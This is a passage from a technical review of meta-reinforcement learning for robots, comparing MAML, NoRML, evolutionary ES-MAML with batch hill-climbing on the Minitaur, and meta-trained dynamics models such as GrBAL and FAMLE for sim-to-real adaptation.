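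The outer step still uses rewards from the simulator, and it trains the starting policy, the network and the offset together. $A_\psi$ can take any values that make a single update work well, even if they don't match the true advantage.

The offset is the same in every environment, so it carries no information about the target. The starting policy must both collect useful rollouts and be a good point to adapt from, and these goals conflict. The offset eases this conflict by letting the policy explore widely and then switch to precise behaviour.

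Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems, using 25 rollouts per update. In the first, a point has to move one unit to the right while all its movements are rotated by an unknown angle. With a reward based on distance, *NoRML* and MAML did about equally well without the offset, and adding it raised the best return from about −1 to −0.4. When the reward was only −1 per step until the point arrived, MAML did much worse, while NoRML still learned to favour movements towards the goal.

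In the second problem, a cart had to balance a pole even though its angle sensor was wrong by up to 10 degrees. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum score, NoRML faster, while domain randomisation failed. In the third, a cheetah had to run even though the connections to its two hip motors might have been swapped. NoRML clearly beat MAML, but domain randomisation achieved a return similar to NoRML's, with a less steady gait. After training, NoRML adapted the cheetah from a single rollout, whereas MAML needed at least five.

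That last result doesn't carry over to every problem. Ada and Ugur (2025), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested NoRML with one rollout on the rotated point and on a two-legged walker with altered mass, inertia, damping and friction. They also trained a model on transitions saved from meta-training. From one real rollout, the model infers how the new environment behaves, then generates further rollouts for the update. These are the average returns after adaptation, with 95% confidence intervals:

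| Data for the update | Rotated point | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real rollouts | −1.20 ± 0.12 | 1755 ± 371 |
| 1 real rollout | −11.49 ± 1.44 | 1609 ± 317 |
| 1 real rollout plus generated ones | −1.02 ± 0.09 | 1845 ± 339 |

One rollout is nearly useless for adapting the point agent, because it contains only ten steps and the rotation can be any angle, whereas the cheetah only has to distinguish swapped motors from normal ones. Generated rollouts solve this problem for the point agent, while on the walker the differences are within the error margins. However, generated rollouts also contain the model's errors, so if the real robot behaves unlike anything in training, all 24 may contain the same mistake.

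Ada and Ugur also tested NoRML on narrower families of walkers, such as walkers that differed only in body mass, and found no significant gain over domain randomisation. This agrees with Gao and Sener's results for MAML on hopping and walking robots. Both NoRML studies used only simulation, and Yang and colleagues list transfer to real robots as future work.

Adapting without a reward still requires sensors. For the puck, $A_\psi$ would need to know where the puck stopped, and that measurement is already enough to calculate the reward. The method is more useful for a walking robot whose joint and tilt sensors can detect a heavy payload but can't measure the robot's speed over the ground. Even there, $A_\psi$ learned which actions to favour from the simulator, so it can favour the wrong ones where the simulator is inaccurate. Without a measured reward, there is no direct way to detect that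 an update has made the robot perform worse, so engineers still need to measure performance on at least some trials before they trust the adapted policy.

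## Adapting a walking robot with evolutionary search

A walking robot makes hundreds of decisions per rollout, each affecting where its feet land next, whereas the hockey-puck policy made only one. In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) used 50 three-second rollouts to adapt a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to changes in weight, voltage and footing. They perturbed the policy's parameters and kept the version that walked best, instead of estimating policy gradients. Policy-gradient MAML failed to improve with the same number of rollouts on the same robot.

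### Why walking makes gradients unreliable

If a legged robot runs the same policy twice, the two rollouts soon diverge. The starting positions differ slightly, the sensors and motors add errors, and the parts wear. These small differences grow because a foot that lands a little late pushes the body differently, which changes the next contact. The two rollouts can therefore have very different returns.

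Policy gradient methods need some randomness on top of this, because they vary the actions to estimate which ones help. A three-second Minitaur rollout has 500 steps with eight commands each, so a policy that samples its actions draws 4,000 random numbers per rollout. Each update then has to estimate the effects of all those variations from a few dozen returns.

A calculation for one parameter shows how the two kinds of randomness interact. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the return and the random variation used to estimate that parameter's gradient. With $K$ rollouts, the true gradient is about $\rho\sqrt{K}$ times the standard error of its estimate when $\rho$ is small. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 25, the standard error is about twice the gradient, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.5 with the same $K$, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the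 time.

Random contacts lower $\rho$ because they change the return for reasons unrelated to the policy's choices. More random actions would raise $\rho$, but they also make the robot stumble. In *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics*, Song and Yang (2020) describe this as a conflict between acting steadily to avoid adding noise and acting randomly to identify the environment.

Perturbing the parameters avoids much of this conflict. The robot changes its parameters once, before the rollout starts, and then always takes the same action in the same situation. It may still walk badly, but it doesn't jerk its legs at random. The Minitaur policy has fewer than 130 parameters, so each rollout involves fewer than 130 random numbers instead of 4,000.

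### An outer step without derivatives

The training method is evolutionary MAML (ES-MAML), which Song, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *ES-MAML*, based on a family of optimisers called evolution strategies. Let $U(\theta, M)$ be the parameters that result from adapting $\theta$ in environment $M$, by whatever procedure the engineer chooses. In the version for the Minitaur, one outer step goes as follows:

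1. Sample $n$ environments $M_i$ from the family, and a random direction $g_i$ for each. A direction is a list of standard normal numbers, one per parameter.
2. Make two copies of the starting policy, $\theta + \sigma g_i$ and $\theta - \sigma g_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation.
3. Adapt both copies in $M_i$ and measure the returns of the adapted policies, $v_i^+$ and $v_i^-$.
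4. Move the starting policy towards the perturbations that led to better adapted policies:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\beta}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_i^+ - v_i^-\right) g_i$$

Both copies in a pair face the same environment, so an unusually hard environment lowers both returns and has little effect on the difference between them.

The earlier example with environments A and B shows that this update accounts for the effect of the inner step. First-order MAML stopped at a start of 0.5, but full MAML moved to 0.2. Perturbing the start of 0.5 by 0.1 in each direction gives a summed loss after adaptation of 0.128 at 0.6 and 0.080 at 0.4, so the estimated slope is $(0.128 - 0.080)/0.2 = 0.24$. This equals the exact derivative of the adapted loss, so the update moves the start down towards 0.2 without computing a second derivative.

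Song, Gao and colleagues also tried a version of ES-MAML that estimates the second derivative. On the ant's direction task, training was faster without that term, which they attribute to noise in the estimate.

The method's main drawback is that it ignores a lot of data. With five rollouts of 200 steps, a policy gradient can use 1,000 state-action pairs, but an evolutionary step uses only five total rewards. Song, Gao and colleagues compared ES-MAML with policy-gradient MAML on four simulated bodies, using very few rollouts. ES-MAML still did as well or better when the task was to run in a set direction, though policy gradients were generally better when it was to reach a set speed. Policy-gradient MAML was also much less stable, and some of its runs failed completely.

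There is little reason to avoid exact gradients when they are easy to compute. On the sine-wave problem, ES-MAML approached the accuracy of ordinary MAML but needed surprisingly many training rounds, even with exact gradients for the inner step.

### Batch hill-climbing

The adaptation procedure doesn't have to be differentiable, because the outer step only compares returns. Song, Gao and colleagues could therefore replace the inner gradient step with *hill-climbing*, in which the robot tries one random perturbation of its parameters and keeps it if the return goes up. The return can never fall from one step to the next if the environment is deterministic, but it can in a noisy environment, where a worse policy may get a higher return by chance in a single rollout.

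*Batch hill-climbing*, the version for the real robot, tries several perturbations before each choice:

1. Make $P$ copies of the current parameters $\theta$ and add a different random perturbation to each, giving $\theta + \alpha g_1, \dots, \theta + \alpha g_P$.
2. Run one rollout with each copy.
3. Keep the parameters with the highest measured return, choosing among the $P$ copies and the current $\theta$.
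4. Repeat for $Q$ rounds.

So the robot tests $Q \times P$ new sets of parameters. The table below shows one round with four candidates, using invented numbers. The robot would have access to only the last column.

| Parameters | True average return | Return in one rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.2 (robot trips) |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 |

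The search picks C instead of B, the best candidate, because of one bad rollout, but it still raises the true return from 1.2 to 1.5.

A gradient estimate from the same data would weight each direction by its change in return, which is −0.1 for A, −1.0 for B, +0.2 for C and −0.3 for D. The weight on B is negative and the largest in magnitude, so the update would mainly move away from B, the best direction in the batch. In their talk *Closing the Sim-To-Real Gap with Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues give this as the main reason for taking the maximum. One corrupted rollout can change a sum by any amount, but a low score changes the maximum only if it belongs to the candidate that would otherwise have scored highest.

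The robot could instead average several rollouts per candidate to reduce noise, but with four rollouts it could then test only one new candidate. If that candidate was B, and its returns were 1.7, 1.5, 1.6 and 0.2, the average would be 1.25, barely above the current policy. Averaging also works properly only if the errors are independent and cancel out in the long run. On a robot, the errors are not independent, because the motors heat up and the battery runs down over successive rollouts, and they don't cancel out, because falls only lower the score.

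Batch hill-climbing is vulnerable to lucky scores. If A had scored 1.6 by chance, the search would have moved to a worse policy. Keeping that score for the next round would make the mistake harder to undo, since a new candidate would have to beat 1.6. Measuring the current policy again each round avoids this but requires an extra rollout.

Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing. The procedure therefore doesn't need the reward normalisation that may have amplified the noise in the hockey-puck experiment.

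Song, Gao and colleagues found hill-climbing especially useful when mistakes are heavily penalized. In the test with four corners and one correct goal, they added large penalties for visiting a wrong corner. Both of their gradient-style inner steps then did much worse, because a noisy step could produce a policy that incurred the penalty or failed to explore, but hill-climbing still made progress. The test supports keeping the best candidate, but it had no noise comparable to a real robot's, so it provides little evidence of how well this rule tolerates unreliable scores.

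To test the effect of noise, Song, Yang and colleagues later applied random forces to a simulated Minitaur until its returns varied about as much as the real robot's, then compared batch hill-climbing with averaging. The batch method had the larger adaptation gain when $P$ was above five, but the final returns were about the same, so its starting policies must have been worse and it had no clear practical advantage on this test. On the point-navigation task with noisy observations, its final returns were significantly higher than those of averaging and improved as $P$ grew.

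### What the regret bound assumes

Song, Yang and colleagues also proved that batch hill-climbing makes progress under severe noise. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. With high probability, the average regret over $Q$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt{Q}} + c_2$$

The first term halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The second comes from measurement errors, so more rounds don't reduce it.

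The theorem allows two kinds of error in the measured returns. Every return may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and a limited number may be too low by any amount. Falls fit the second kind well. No return may be too high by more than the fixed amount, for the reason that the lucky score for A illustrates. The errors don't have to be independent or average to zero.

The remaining assumptions are much harder to meet. The return must be a concave function of the parameters, like a single smooth hill, but a walking robot may have several good gaits with bad ones in between. The number of candidates $P$ must also be large enough relative to the number of ruined rollouts.

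Ten candidates also explore very little of the parameter space. In 130 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best direction. The best-aligned of ten random perturbations moves, on average, only about 13% of its length in the best direction. The theorem gives a reason to prefer the maximum over the average, but no way to predict what five rounds will achieve on a robot.

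Meta-training may make up for some of this by finding a starting policy whose random perturbations are unusually informative. On the point-navigation task, Song, Gao and colleagues found that ES-MAML learned a starting policy whose perturbations each sent the point in a different direction, so the total rewards from a few perturbations were enough to locate the goal. Policy-gradient MAML instead learned to make many tiny movements and compare the rewards along the way. A walking policy might similarly learn parameters whose perturbations turn the robot left or right rather than knocking it over, but nobody checked this on the Minitaur.

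### Training the Minitaur in simulation

The Minitaur has two motors in each leg. Its policy receives the body's roll and pitch, the eight motor angles and a signal that marks the phase of the gait. It outputs a swing and an extension for each leg. The reward at each step is

$$\min(v, v_{\max})\,dt - 0.005\sum_{i=1}^{8}\tau_i\,\omega_i\,dt$$

where $v$ is the forward speed, $\tau_i$ and $\omega_i$ are the torque and speed of motor $i$, and $dt$ is the length of the step. The speed limit $v_{\max}$ rises from zero to 1.3 metres per second over the first 0.6 seconds and then stays there. The first term is therefore the distance walked, up to about 3.5 metres per rollout, and the second is a small charge for energy.

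Song, Yang and colleagues trained the policy in PyBullet, a free physics simulator, and varied seven properties:

| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Body mass | 75% to 150% of normal |
| Leg mass | 75% to 150% of normal |
| Battery voltage | 14.8 to 16.8 V |
| Motor damping | 0 to 0.02 |
| Motor strength | 70% to 100% |
| Foot friction coefficient | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Control delay | 0 to 0.05 s |

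They also added noise to the observations and randomised the robot's initial position, so the starting policy would learn to work with a noisy search. A rollout ended early if the body dropped below 13 cm or tilted too far.

### Fifty rollouts on the real robot

The team then altered the robot in two ways. In the first condition, they lowered the power supply from 16.8 V to 10 V and fixed a 500-gram weight to the robot's right side. The weight was about 8% of the robot's mass, so the total mass was still inside the training range. But training had never included a voltage below 14.8 V or a centre of mass shifted to one side. In the second condition, they replaced the rubber feet with tennis balls to make the feet slip. Song, Yang and colleagues report no friction coefficient for the tennis balls, so it isn't clear how far this condition was from the training range.

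In both conditions, the robot adapted through five rounds of batch hill-climbing with ten candidates each ($Q = 5$, $P = 10$), for a total of 50 rollouts, or 150 seconds of walking, not counting the time between rollouts. A motion capture system measured the robot's position to calculate the reward, so this method relied on laboratory equipment, as the puck policy did with its ceiling camera. A cable connected the robot to the computer that ran the policy.

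With the extra weight and low voltage, the unadapted robot leaned and turned to the right. According to Song and Yang, adaptation straightened its posture after 30 rollouts and fully balanced it after 50, by which point its return had doubled. With tennis balls for feet, the unadapted robot slipped constantly and its path varied widely between rollouts. The robot walked significantly further with the adapted policy.

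Song and Yang compare the 50 rollouts with the roughly 90,000 needed to train a policy from scratch in a noiseless simulation. The comparison shows how valuable a pretrained policy is, but any policy pretrained in simulation would have that advantage, even without meta-training.

The more relevant baselines ran on the robot. A domain-randomised policy, also trained with evolution strategies, performed about as well as the ES-MAML policy before adaptation and clearly worse than it after adaptation. Policy-gradient MAML also started at about the same level as ES-MAML, and used its 50 rollouts for two gradient steps of 25 each. Its return didn't improve with the weight and low voltage, and decreased with the tennis balls.

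### The same comparison in simulation

Policy-gradient MAML failed in the simulator too, so the physical robot's noise can't fully explain the failure. Song, Yang and colleagues ran two tests with 50 rollouts for each method. One drew new environments from anywhere in the training ranges. The other set the properties to the ends of those ranges, which is harder but doesn't go outside them.

Adaptation improved ES-MAML's policy in both tests. The starting policy did worse at the ends of the ranges, but adaptation raised the return to about the level of the easier test. With policy-gradient MAML, adaptation lowered the return in the easier test and did not improve it in the harder one.

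Some of ES-MAML's gain may be unrelated to the dynamics. Training rollouts lasted 500 steps and test rollouts 1,000, because the team found that policies could overfit to episode length and fail soon after step 500. Hill-climbing corrected some of these falls, which is useful, but this fixes a training defect and doesn't show that the policy adapted to different friction or mass. In other test environments, the policy veered to one side because of changes in voltage or motor strength. Correcting those errors is the kind of adaptation needed to handle a simulator gap.

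In both tests, the strongest policy trained with policy gradients was the domain-randomised one, which agrees with Gao and Sener's results for walking robots. The robot experiment therefore has a gap, because it did not test this strong simulator baseline on the real Minitaur with the weight or the tennis balls. The domain-randomised policy it used there was trained with evolution strategies.

### Why gradients worked for the puck but not for the legs

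Song, Yang and colleagues think noisy gradient estimates probably caused the failure. They also suggest that policy-gradient MAML may adapt to changes in reward but not in dynamics. The puck experiment is evidence against the second explanation, because friction and mass varied in it and the updates mostly helped.

Rollout length and action-space size explain this better. In *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) derived limits on how many samples each kind of search needs to reach a nearly zero gradient. The limit grows with $d^2$ for perturbed parameters, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and with $p^2 H^4$ for perturbed actions, where $p$ is the number of values in one action and $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout.

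The worst-case limits favour random actions for the puck and random parameters for the Minitaur's legs, which matches what happened. The puck policy chose two numbers once, so $p^2H^4$ is only 4, while its network had more than 600 parameters, so $d^2$ is above 360,000. For the Minitaur, $p^2H^4$ is about four trillion and $d^2$ is below 17,000. The limits have unknown constants, so the size of the ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

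Vemula and colleagues also tested the prediction. On a digit-recognition task with one decision and 21,840 parameters, exploring with random actions led to faster learning than exploring with random parameters. For a simulated swimmer and cheetah with simple linear policies, random actions worked better in short rollouts and random parameters worked better in long ones. In a separate test, the parameter search needed more samples when the dynamics were noisier, so noise can slow evolutionary methods too. All of these experiments trained policies in a single environment, without meta-learning.

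The number of rollouts per update doesn't explain the difference by itself, because Arndt and colleagues used 16 for the puck, fewer than the 25 used for the Minitaur. It could still matter combined with the long rollouts, since 25 may be plenty when a rollout involves two numbers but far too few when it involves 4,000.

The software is another possible cause. Song, Yang and colleagues used the 2017 implementation of policy-gradient MAML and searched for good settings, but that code contained the gradient error that ProMP corrected. The experiment is therefore evidence against an early form of the method, and a newer form might have done better.

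| Possible cause | Puck | Minitaur | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from contacts | One hit, then sliding | Feet strike the ground constantly | Not separately, and the gradient method also failed in simulation |
| Long rollouts and large actions | 2 numbers, once | 8 numbers, 500 times | Yes, by Vemula and colleagues, but without MAML |
| Rollouts per update | 16 | 25 | Not on the Minitaur |
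| Gradient estimator | PPO outer step and learned inner step size | 2017 code with tuned settings | No |

The biggest open question is whether the Minitaur needed meta-training. ES-MAML differed from policy-gradient MAML in its starting policy, its deterministic actions and its update rule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. The domain-randomised policy got no updates on the robot. Song, Yang and colleagues didn't test the obvious combination of training a policy with domain randomisation and then running batch hill-climbing on it for 50 rollouts. If that had also doubled the return, the improvement would be due to the search. An engineer can make this comparison in simulation before running ES-MAML's outer loop, which takes more computation because it runs a complete adaptation for every perturbed copy of the starting policy.

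## Adapting a dynamics model instead of the policy

The Minitaur's 50 rollouts could total up to 25,000 time steps, but batch hill-climbing used only the 50 returns. A learned *dynamics model* can use every step. It is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so each step supplies both an input and the correct answer. A planner then chooses the robot's actions by comparing the model's predictions for different options. In this approach, MAML trains the dynamics model's parameters and the inner step changes them, and the robot may have no policy network.

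### A training signal at every step

Suppose a model predicts how far the box will slide, and its current parameters match a friction coefficient of 0.2. For a shove at 2 metres per second, it predicts a slide of 102 cm, but on the rough table the box stops after 34 cm. That error is enough to correct the model without anyone scoring the shove. Once the model matches a friction coefficient of 0.6, the planner can search for the speed that should slide the box 50 cm, which is 2.4 metres per second. If the mark moves to 80 cm, the planner can use the same model to find the new speed, 3.1 metres per second, without new data, whereas a policy trained only for the 50 cm mark would have to adapt again.

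For longer tasks, many systems use *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). The planner draws many random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and scores the predictions with a reward function. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with better scores. The robot carries out only the first action before planning again from its newly measured state, which limits how much prediction errors build up.

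Updating the dynamics model requires no reward, but the planner still needs one that it can calculate from predicted states. NoRML also adapts from state changes alone, but it has to learn in simulation how those changes should alter the policy.

Meta-training is also simpler, because recorded transitions don't depend on the model's parameters the way rollouts depend on a policy's. Ordinary automatic differentiation therefore gives the correct outer gradient.

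The main drawback is that a planner searches for actions with high predicted reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. The planner also has to run the model many times between actions.

### GrBAL and ReBAL

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to a dynamics model that adapts at every time step. Their gradient-based adaptive learner, GrBAL, allows for the possibility that the environment has changed at any moment, and assumes only that conditions stay the same over a short stretch of time. The inner step uses the last $M$ transitions:

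$$\theta'_t = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=t-M}^{t-1} \log p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The outer step then scores the adapted model on the next $K$ transitions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=t}^{t+K-1} \log p_{\theta'_t}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)\right]$$

The expectation is over stretches of $M + K$ steps from recorded data. Nagabandi and colleagues gave the predictions a fixed variance, so maximising the log-probability is the same as minimising the squared prediction error. The outer step can also tune $\alpha$.

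On the robot, each time step goes as follows:

1. Take one gradient step from $\theta$ on the last $M$ transitions.
2. Plan with the adapted model.
3. Carry out the first action and record the result.
4. Discard the adapted parameters and return to $\theta$.

For the simulated cheetah, $M$ and $K$ were both 32, and the planner compared 2,500 sequences of 15 actions. Other values of $M$ and $K$ gave similar returns.

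Because each update starts again from $\theta$, a bad update can't damage the next one, and the parameters can't drift as they did in the randomised hockey-puck policy. However, Nagabandi and Clavera (2019) acknowledge in *Robots that learn to adapt* that the robot does no better the hundredth time it encounters a new setting than the first.

ReBAL, the recurrence-based version, has the same objective but replaces the gradient step with a recurrent network. The network updates its hidden state from recent transitions while its weights stay fixed. Training must therefore learn the whole update rule, whereas GrBAL's rule is always gradient descent.

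### Broken joints, slopes and floating platforms

Nagabandi and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots:

| Robot | Varied in training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Which joint is disabled | A joint that always worked in training; a change of disabled joint during the rollout |
| Cheetah | Gentle slopes, up or down | A gentle slope, a steep slope, and a steep hill |
| Cheetah | Damping and friction of floating blocks | A new set of blocks |
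| Ant | Which leg is crippled | A leg that always worked in training; a leg that fails during the rollout |

Each model had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience. The most informative baseline was *dynamic evaluation*, which trains a model in the ordinary way and then takes a gradient step on the last $M$ transitions at every time step. Its updates work like GrBAL's, so the comparison tests whether the meta-trained starting point matters. The Minitaur experiment lacked a baseline of this kind.

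GrBAL and ReBAL outperformed the baselines, and GrBAL did better overall. Dynamic evaluation handled unfamiliar environments better than a model with no updates, but did worse than that model when conditions changed quickly. GrBAL even beat an "oracle" model with unlimited training data from the test environment, both on the floating blocks and when the ant's leg failed during a rollout. The oracle didn't adapt, so it could probably predict only an average of the different blocks, or of the ant before and after its injury.

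The paper also compares GrBAL with policies trained until they stopped improving, which took the equivalent of about two days of experience. GrBAL came close to policy-gradient MAML on the cheetah with a disabled joint, but not on the crippled ant. The paper reports that GrBAL used 1,000 times less data, but two days is only 16 to 32 times as long as GrBAL's 1.5 to 3 hours.

In a separate test, they trained models of a simulated arm on different ranges of disturbing forces, with the same amount of data for each. The model trained on the widest range did best, and the one trained without disturbances did worst. The models trained on three intermediate ranges did about equally well on a force outside all of them.

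### A six-legged robot trained on real data

Nagabandi and colleagues then used GrBAL on a small six-legged robot that receives two commands, one for the legs on each side, ten times a second. A motion capture system tracked the robot's position, and the planner chose commands to make it follow a path on the floor.

On the three surfaces used in training, adaptation made no overall difference. Over twelve combinations of surface and path, the average cost of deviating from the path was 4.23 with GrBAL and 4.24 with an ordinary model. In conditions not included in training (a missing leg, a slope, a payload to pull or an error in the measured position), GrBAL followed the path much better than the ordinary model or dynamic evaluation.

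All the training data came from the real robot. The team ran random commands on carpet, styrofoam and turf for about 30 minutes each, with a safety policy to keep the robot inside the test area. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can adapt to changes in its body or surroundings, but it doesn't test transfer from a simulator to a real robot.

*Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Levy, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) adapts a full-size off-road vehicle's dynamics model, a neural network trained on 9.5 hours of real driving. Five times a second, the vehicle uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating values from noisy measurements, to adjust how it combines several learned versions of the network's last layer. Meta-training differentiates through these filter updates, much as MAML differentiates through gradient steps. In four runs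 with adaptation and four without, adaptation reduced the average prediction error from 4.88 to 3.10 metres and the time for three laps from 155 to 131 seconds. The vehicle crossed its rollover safety limit an average of 3.8 times per run with adaptation and 13 times without it.

### Walking robots that start in simulation

In *Fast Online Adaptation in Robotics through Meta-Learning Embeddings of Simulated Priors*, Kaushik, Anne and Mouret (2020) tested the move from simulation to real robots. They trained one dynamics model with MAML and another with their own method, FAMLE, then adapted both on a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Training covered 20 simulated faults. Because they couldn't learn an accurate enough model of every joint movement, the planner chose a new gait once a second instead of commanding each motor.

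The robot had to walk to a goal 2.5 metres away within 80 steps. It had a blocked leg, a 30-degree error in its measured orientation, or both. Under each of these three conditions, it succeeded in 40% of trials with the MAML model, all trials with FAMLE, and none with a model trained from scratch on the robot.

They also taught a Minitaur to walk:

| Starting model | Real data | Greatest distance walked |
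|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 130 seconds | 0.3 m |
| MAML | 90 seconds | 1.6 m |
| FAMLE | 60 seconds | 4.8 m |

An ordinary model trained on the standard simulated Minitaur worked immediately in simulation, but on the real robot it overloaded the motors and the robot didn't move. That model isn't a fair baseline for MAML because it didn't adapt and wasn't trained on varied conditions. A fairer comparison, which is missing, would train an ordinary model on all the simulated conditions and then give it the same updates on the robot.

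FAMLE adds an input vector to the model, similar to CAVIA's context parameters, but learns a separate starting value of the vector for each training condition. The robot picks the value that best explains its recent data, then updates it together with all the network's weights. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a single starting point can't be close enough to the right parameters for very different faults. That is plausible, but FAMLE also uses Reptile instead of MAML for meta-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multiple starting points.

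### The hockey puck revisited

Noise also affects model updates. In their later study of the hockey puck, Arndt and colleagues trained a model in the MuJoCo simulator to predict where the puck would stop, then adapted it to recorded shots from the real arm. The model keeps an estimate of the hidden dynamics and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. After each shot, one network produces a new estimate with its own uncertainty, and a Kalman filter combines the two estimates.

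If the hidden property were simply friction, the calculation might look like this. The current estimate is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a shot suggests 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight on the new value is

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.8$$

so the estimate moves to $0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. As the uncertainty falls, later shots move the estimate less. An ordinary gradient step has no such mechanism, and an unlucky shot can move the parameters as far at the end as at the beginning.

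On the real pucks, the filter brought the average prediction error below 14 cm after 8 shots, while a recurrent network needed 12 and MAML with four shots per update needed about 20 to match them. MAML with one shot per update improved faster at first but levelled off at a fairly large error. The filter and the recurrent network had performed about equally well on the simulated puck, so the filter's advantage over the recurrent network appeared only when the data differed from the training simulations.

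Arndt and colleagues also concluded that adapting a model takes less data than adapting a policy. With the red puck, the model's prediction error after 7 shots was 14.2 cm, about the same as their earlier MAML policy's error after 16. With the blue puck, the model's error after 16 shots was 13.3 cm, less than half the policy's. However, these errors measure different things, because the policy had to choose a swing that sent the puck to a target, whereas the model only had to predict the results of random swings. Nobody used the adapted model to aim real shots, and a planner might have chosen swings whose results the model predicted less accurately.

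*Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further difficulty with gradient updates. It represents the dynamics as a weighted sum of learned functions and adapts only the weights of the sum, using least squares. When a property of a simulated oscillator changed, this model became accurate again within about five seconds, while a MAML model set up with five inner steps barely adapted when it took one step per update. GrBAL is trained to adapt in exactly one step, so the test doesn't show that MAML is always too slow.

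Too many updates can also hurt performance. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fine-tuned dynamics models of simulated robots on three episodes of data for up to 10,000 gradient steps. Performance eventually collapsed for every gradient-based method. It collapsed even for a model that received the environment's true properties as an input, which suggests that the updates were fitting noise. These models came from ordinary pretraining, but the result gives engineers using MAML a good reason to keep the number of updates close to the number used in training.

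### Pushing unfamiliar objects

*MetaPusher* (Lee, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2026) provides the baseline that was missing from the work on walking robots. It uses MAML to train a model of how objects move when a robot arm pushes them across a table, with 2,000 pushes for each of 238 simulated objects. The model receives the object's outline, so adaptation mainly has to account for properties a camera can't see, such as friction and the distribution of mass.

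The arm starts the task with no data on the new object. After each push, the system updates the model with a gradient step on the pushes so far. It starts each update from the current parameters, whereas GrBAL returns to its original ones. The planner keeps a tree of possible future pushes. It removes the branches that the last push ruled out, recalculates the rest with the updated model, and searches further if no branch still reaches the goal.

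The main baseline was a network with the same architecture that trained on all the simulated objects in the ordinary way and also adapted during the task. In simulation, with 50 trials on each of four new objects, the results were:

| Starting model | Planner | Success | Average pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | MPPI | 71.5% | 22.5 |
| MAML | MPPI | 85.0% | 16.1 |
| Ordinary training | Tree search | 98.0% | 12.0 |
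| MAML | Tree search | 100% | 9.1 |

MAML helped with both planners, but changing the planner helped more. With the better planner, MAML raised the success rate by only two percentage points, though it still saved about three pushes per trial.

The full system also succeeded in every real trial with four objects, although its model had trained only in simulation. To test the model separately, the team recorded 600 real pushes for each of five objects and held back 200 to measure prediction error. The MAML model generally became accurate after fewer pushes than the ordinary one, and for some objects it stayed more accurate throughout the test. This is some of the most direct evidence that MAML can help a dynamics model transfer from a simulator to a real robot, but it covers only slow pushes on a flat table, where the arm can stop and plan between actions.

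### Ordinary pretraining with a few minutes of real data

Other systems pretrain a model in simulation and adapt it on the robot without meta-training. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train networks in simulation to predict dynamics, rewards and long-term returns from the robot's own sensors. On the real robot, they update only the dynamics network, using its prediction errors. The reward network stays fixed, so nobody has to measure rewards at the deployment site. They argue that the reward network only needs to rank states correctly, for example by scoring a state higher when a peg is closer to its hole. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method improved performance on two assembly tasks and helped a four-legged robot walk better on foam and a slippery slope.

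*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (Remonda, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Prior-Informed Adaptation, that adapted to a full-size race car with less than an hour of real driving. The method pretrains a network on data from a simple set of vehicle equations and from Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator. The network receives a label for the source and track of each piece of data. During adaptation, the share of pretraining data in each training batch falls gradually from 100% to 50%. The planner avoids actions for which several estimates of the long-term return disagree.

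Before each stage of the real test, the team pretrained the model again with all the real data collected so far:

| Real data before the stage | Successful episodes | Best valid time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | None |
| 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 51.43 s |
| 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 50.18 s |
| 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 49.55 s |

A conventional controller based on a hand-built model took 52.47 seconds. Real driving made up at most 1.13% of the pretraining data. The simulated data was essential, since when the team used real data alone, the car drove so erratically that they ended the test.

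In tests that used Assetto Corsa as the target, pretraining worked best with data from both simulators. Pretraining on the simple equations alone led to 46 failures during adaptation, and pretraining on Assetto Corsa data from other tracks led to 18. Adding a little data from the equations to the Assetto Corsa data reduced the number to 11. Some of that improvement came from knowing the track layout, because the team ran the equations on the test track.

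The real-world test used one track and one surface. Unlike Simulation Distillation, this method also trains its reward and return estimates on the target, so the car needs a measured reward. Neither study used a MAML starting point, so it is unclear whether meta-training would have reduced the real data needed.

The methods differ in how closely they follow MAML:

| Method | Source of training data | What changes on the target | Relation to MAML |
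|---|---|---|---|
| GrBAL on the six-legged robot | Real robot | All weights | Uses MAML |
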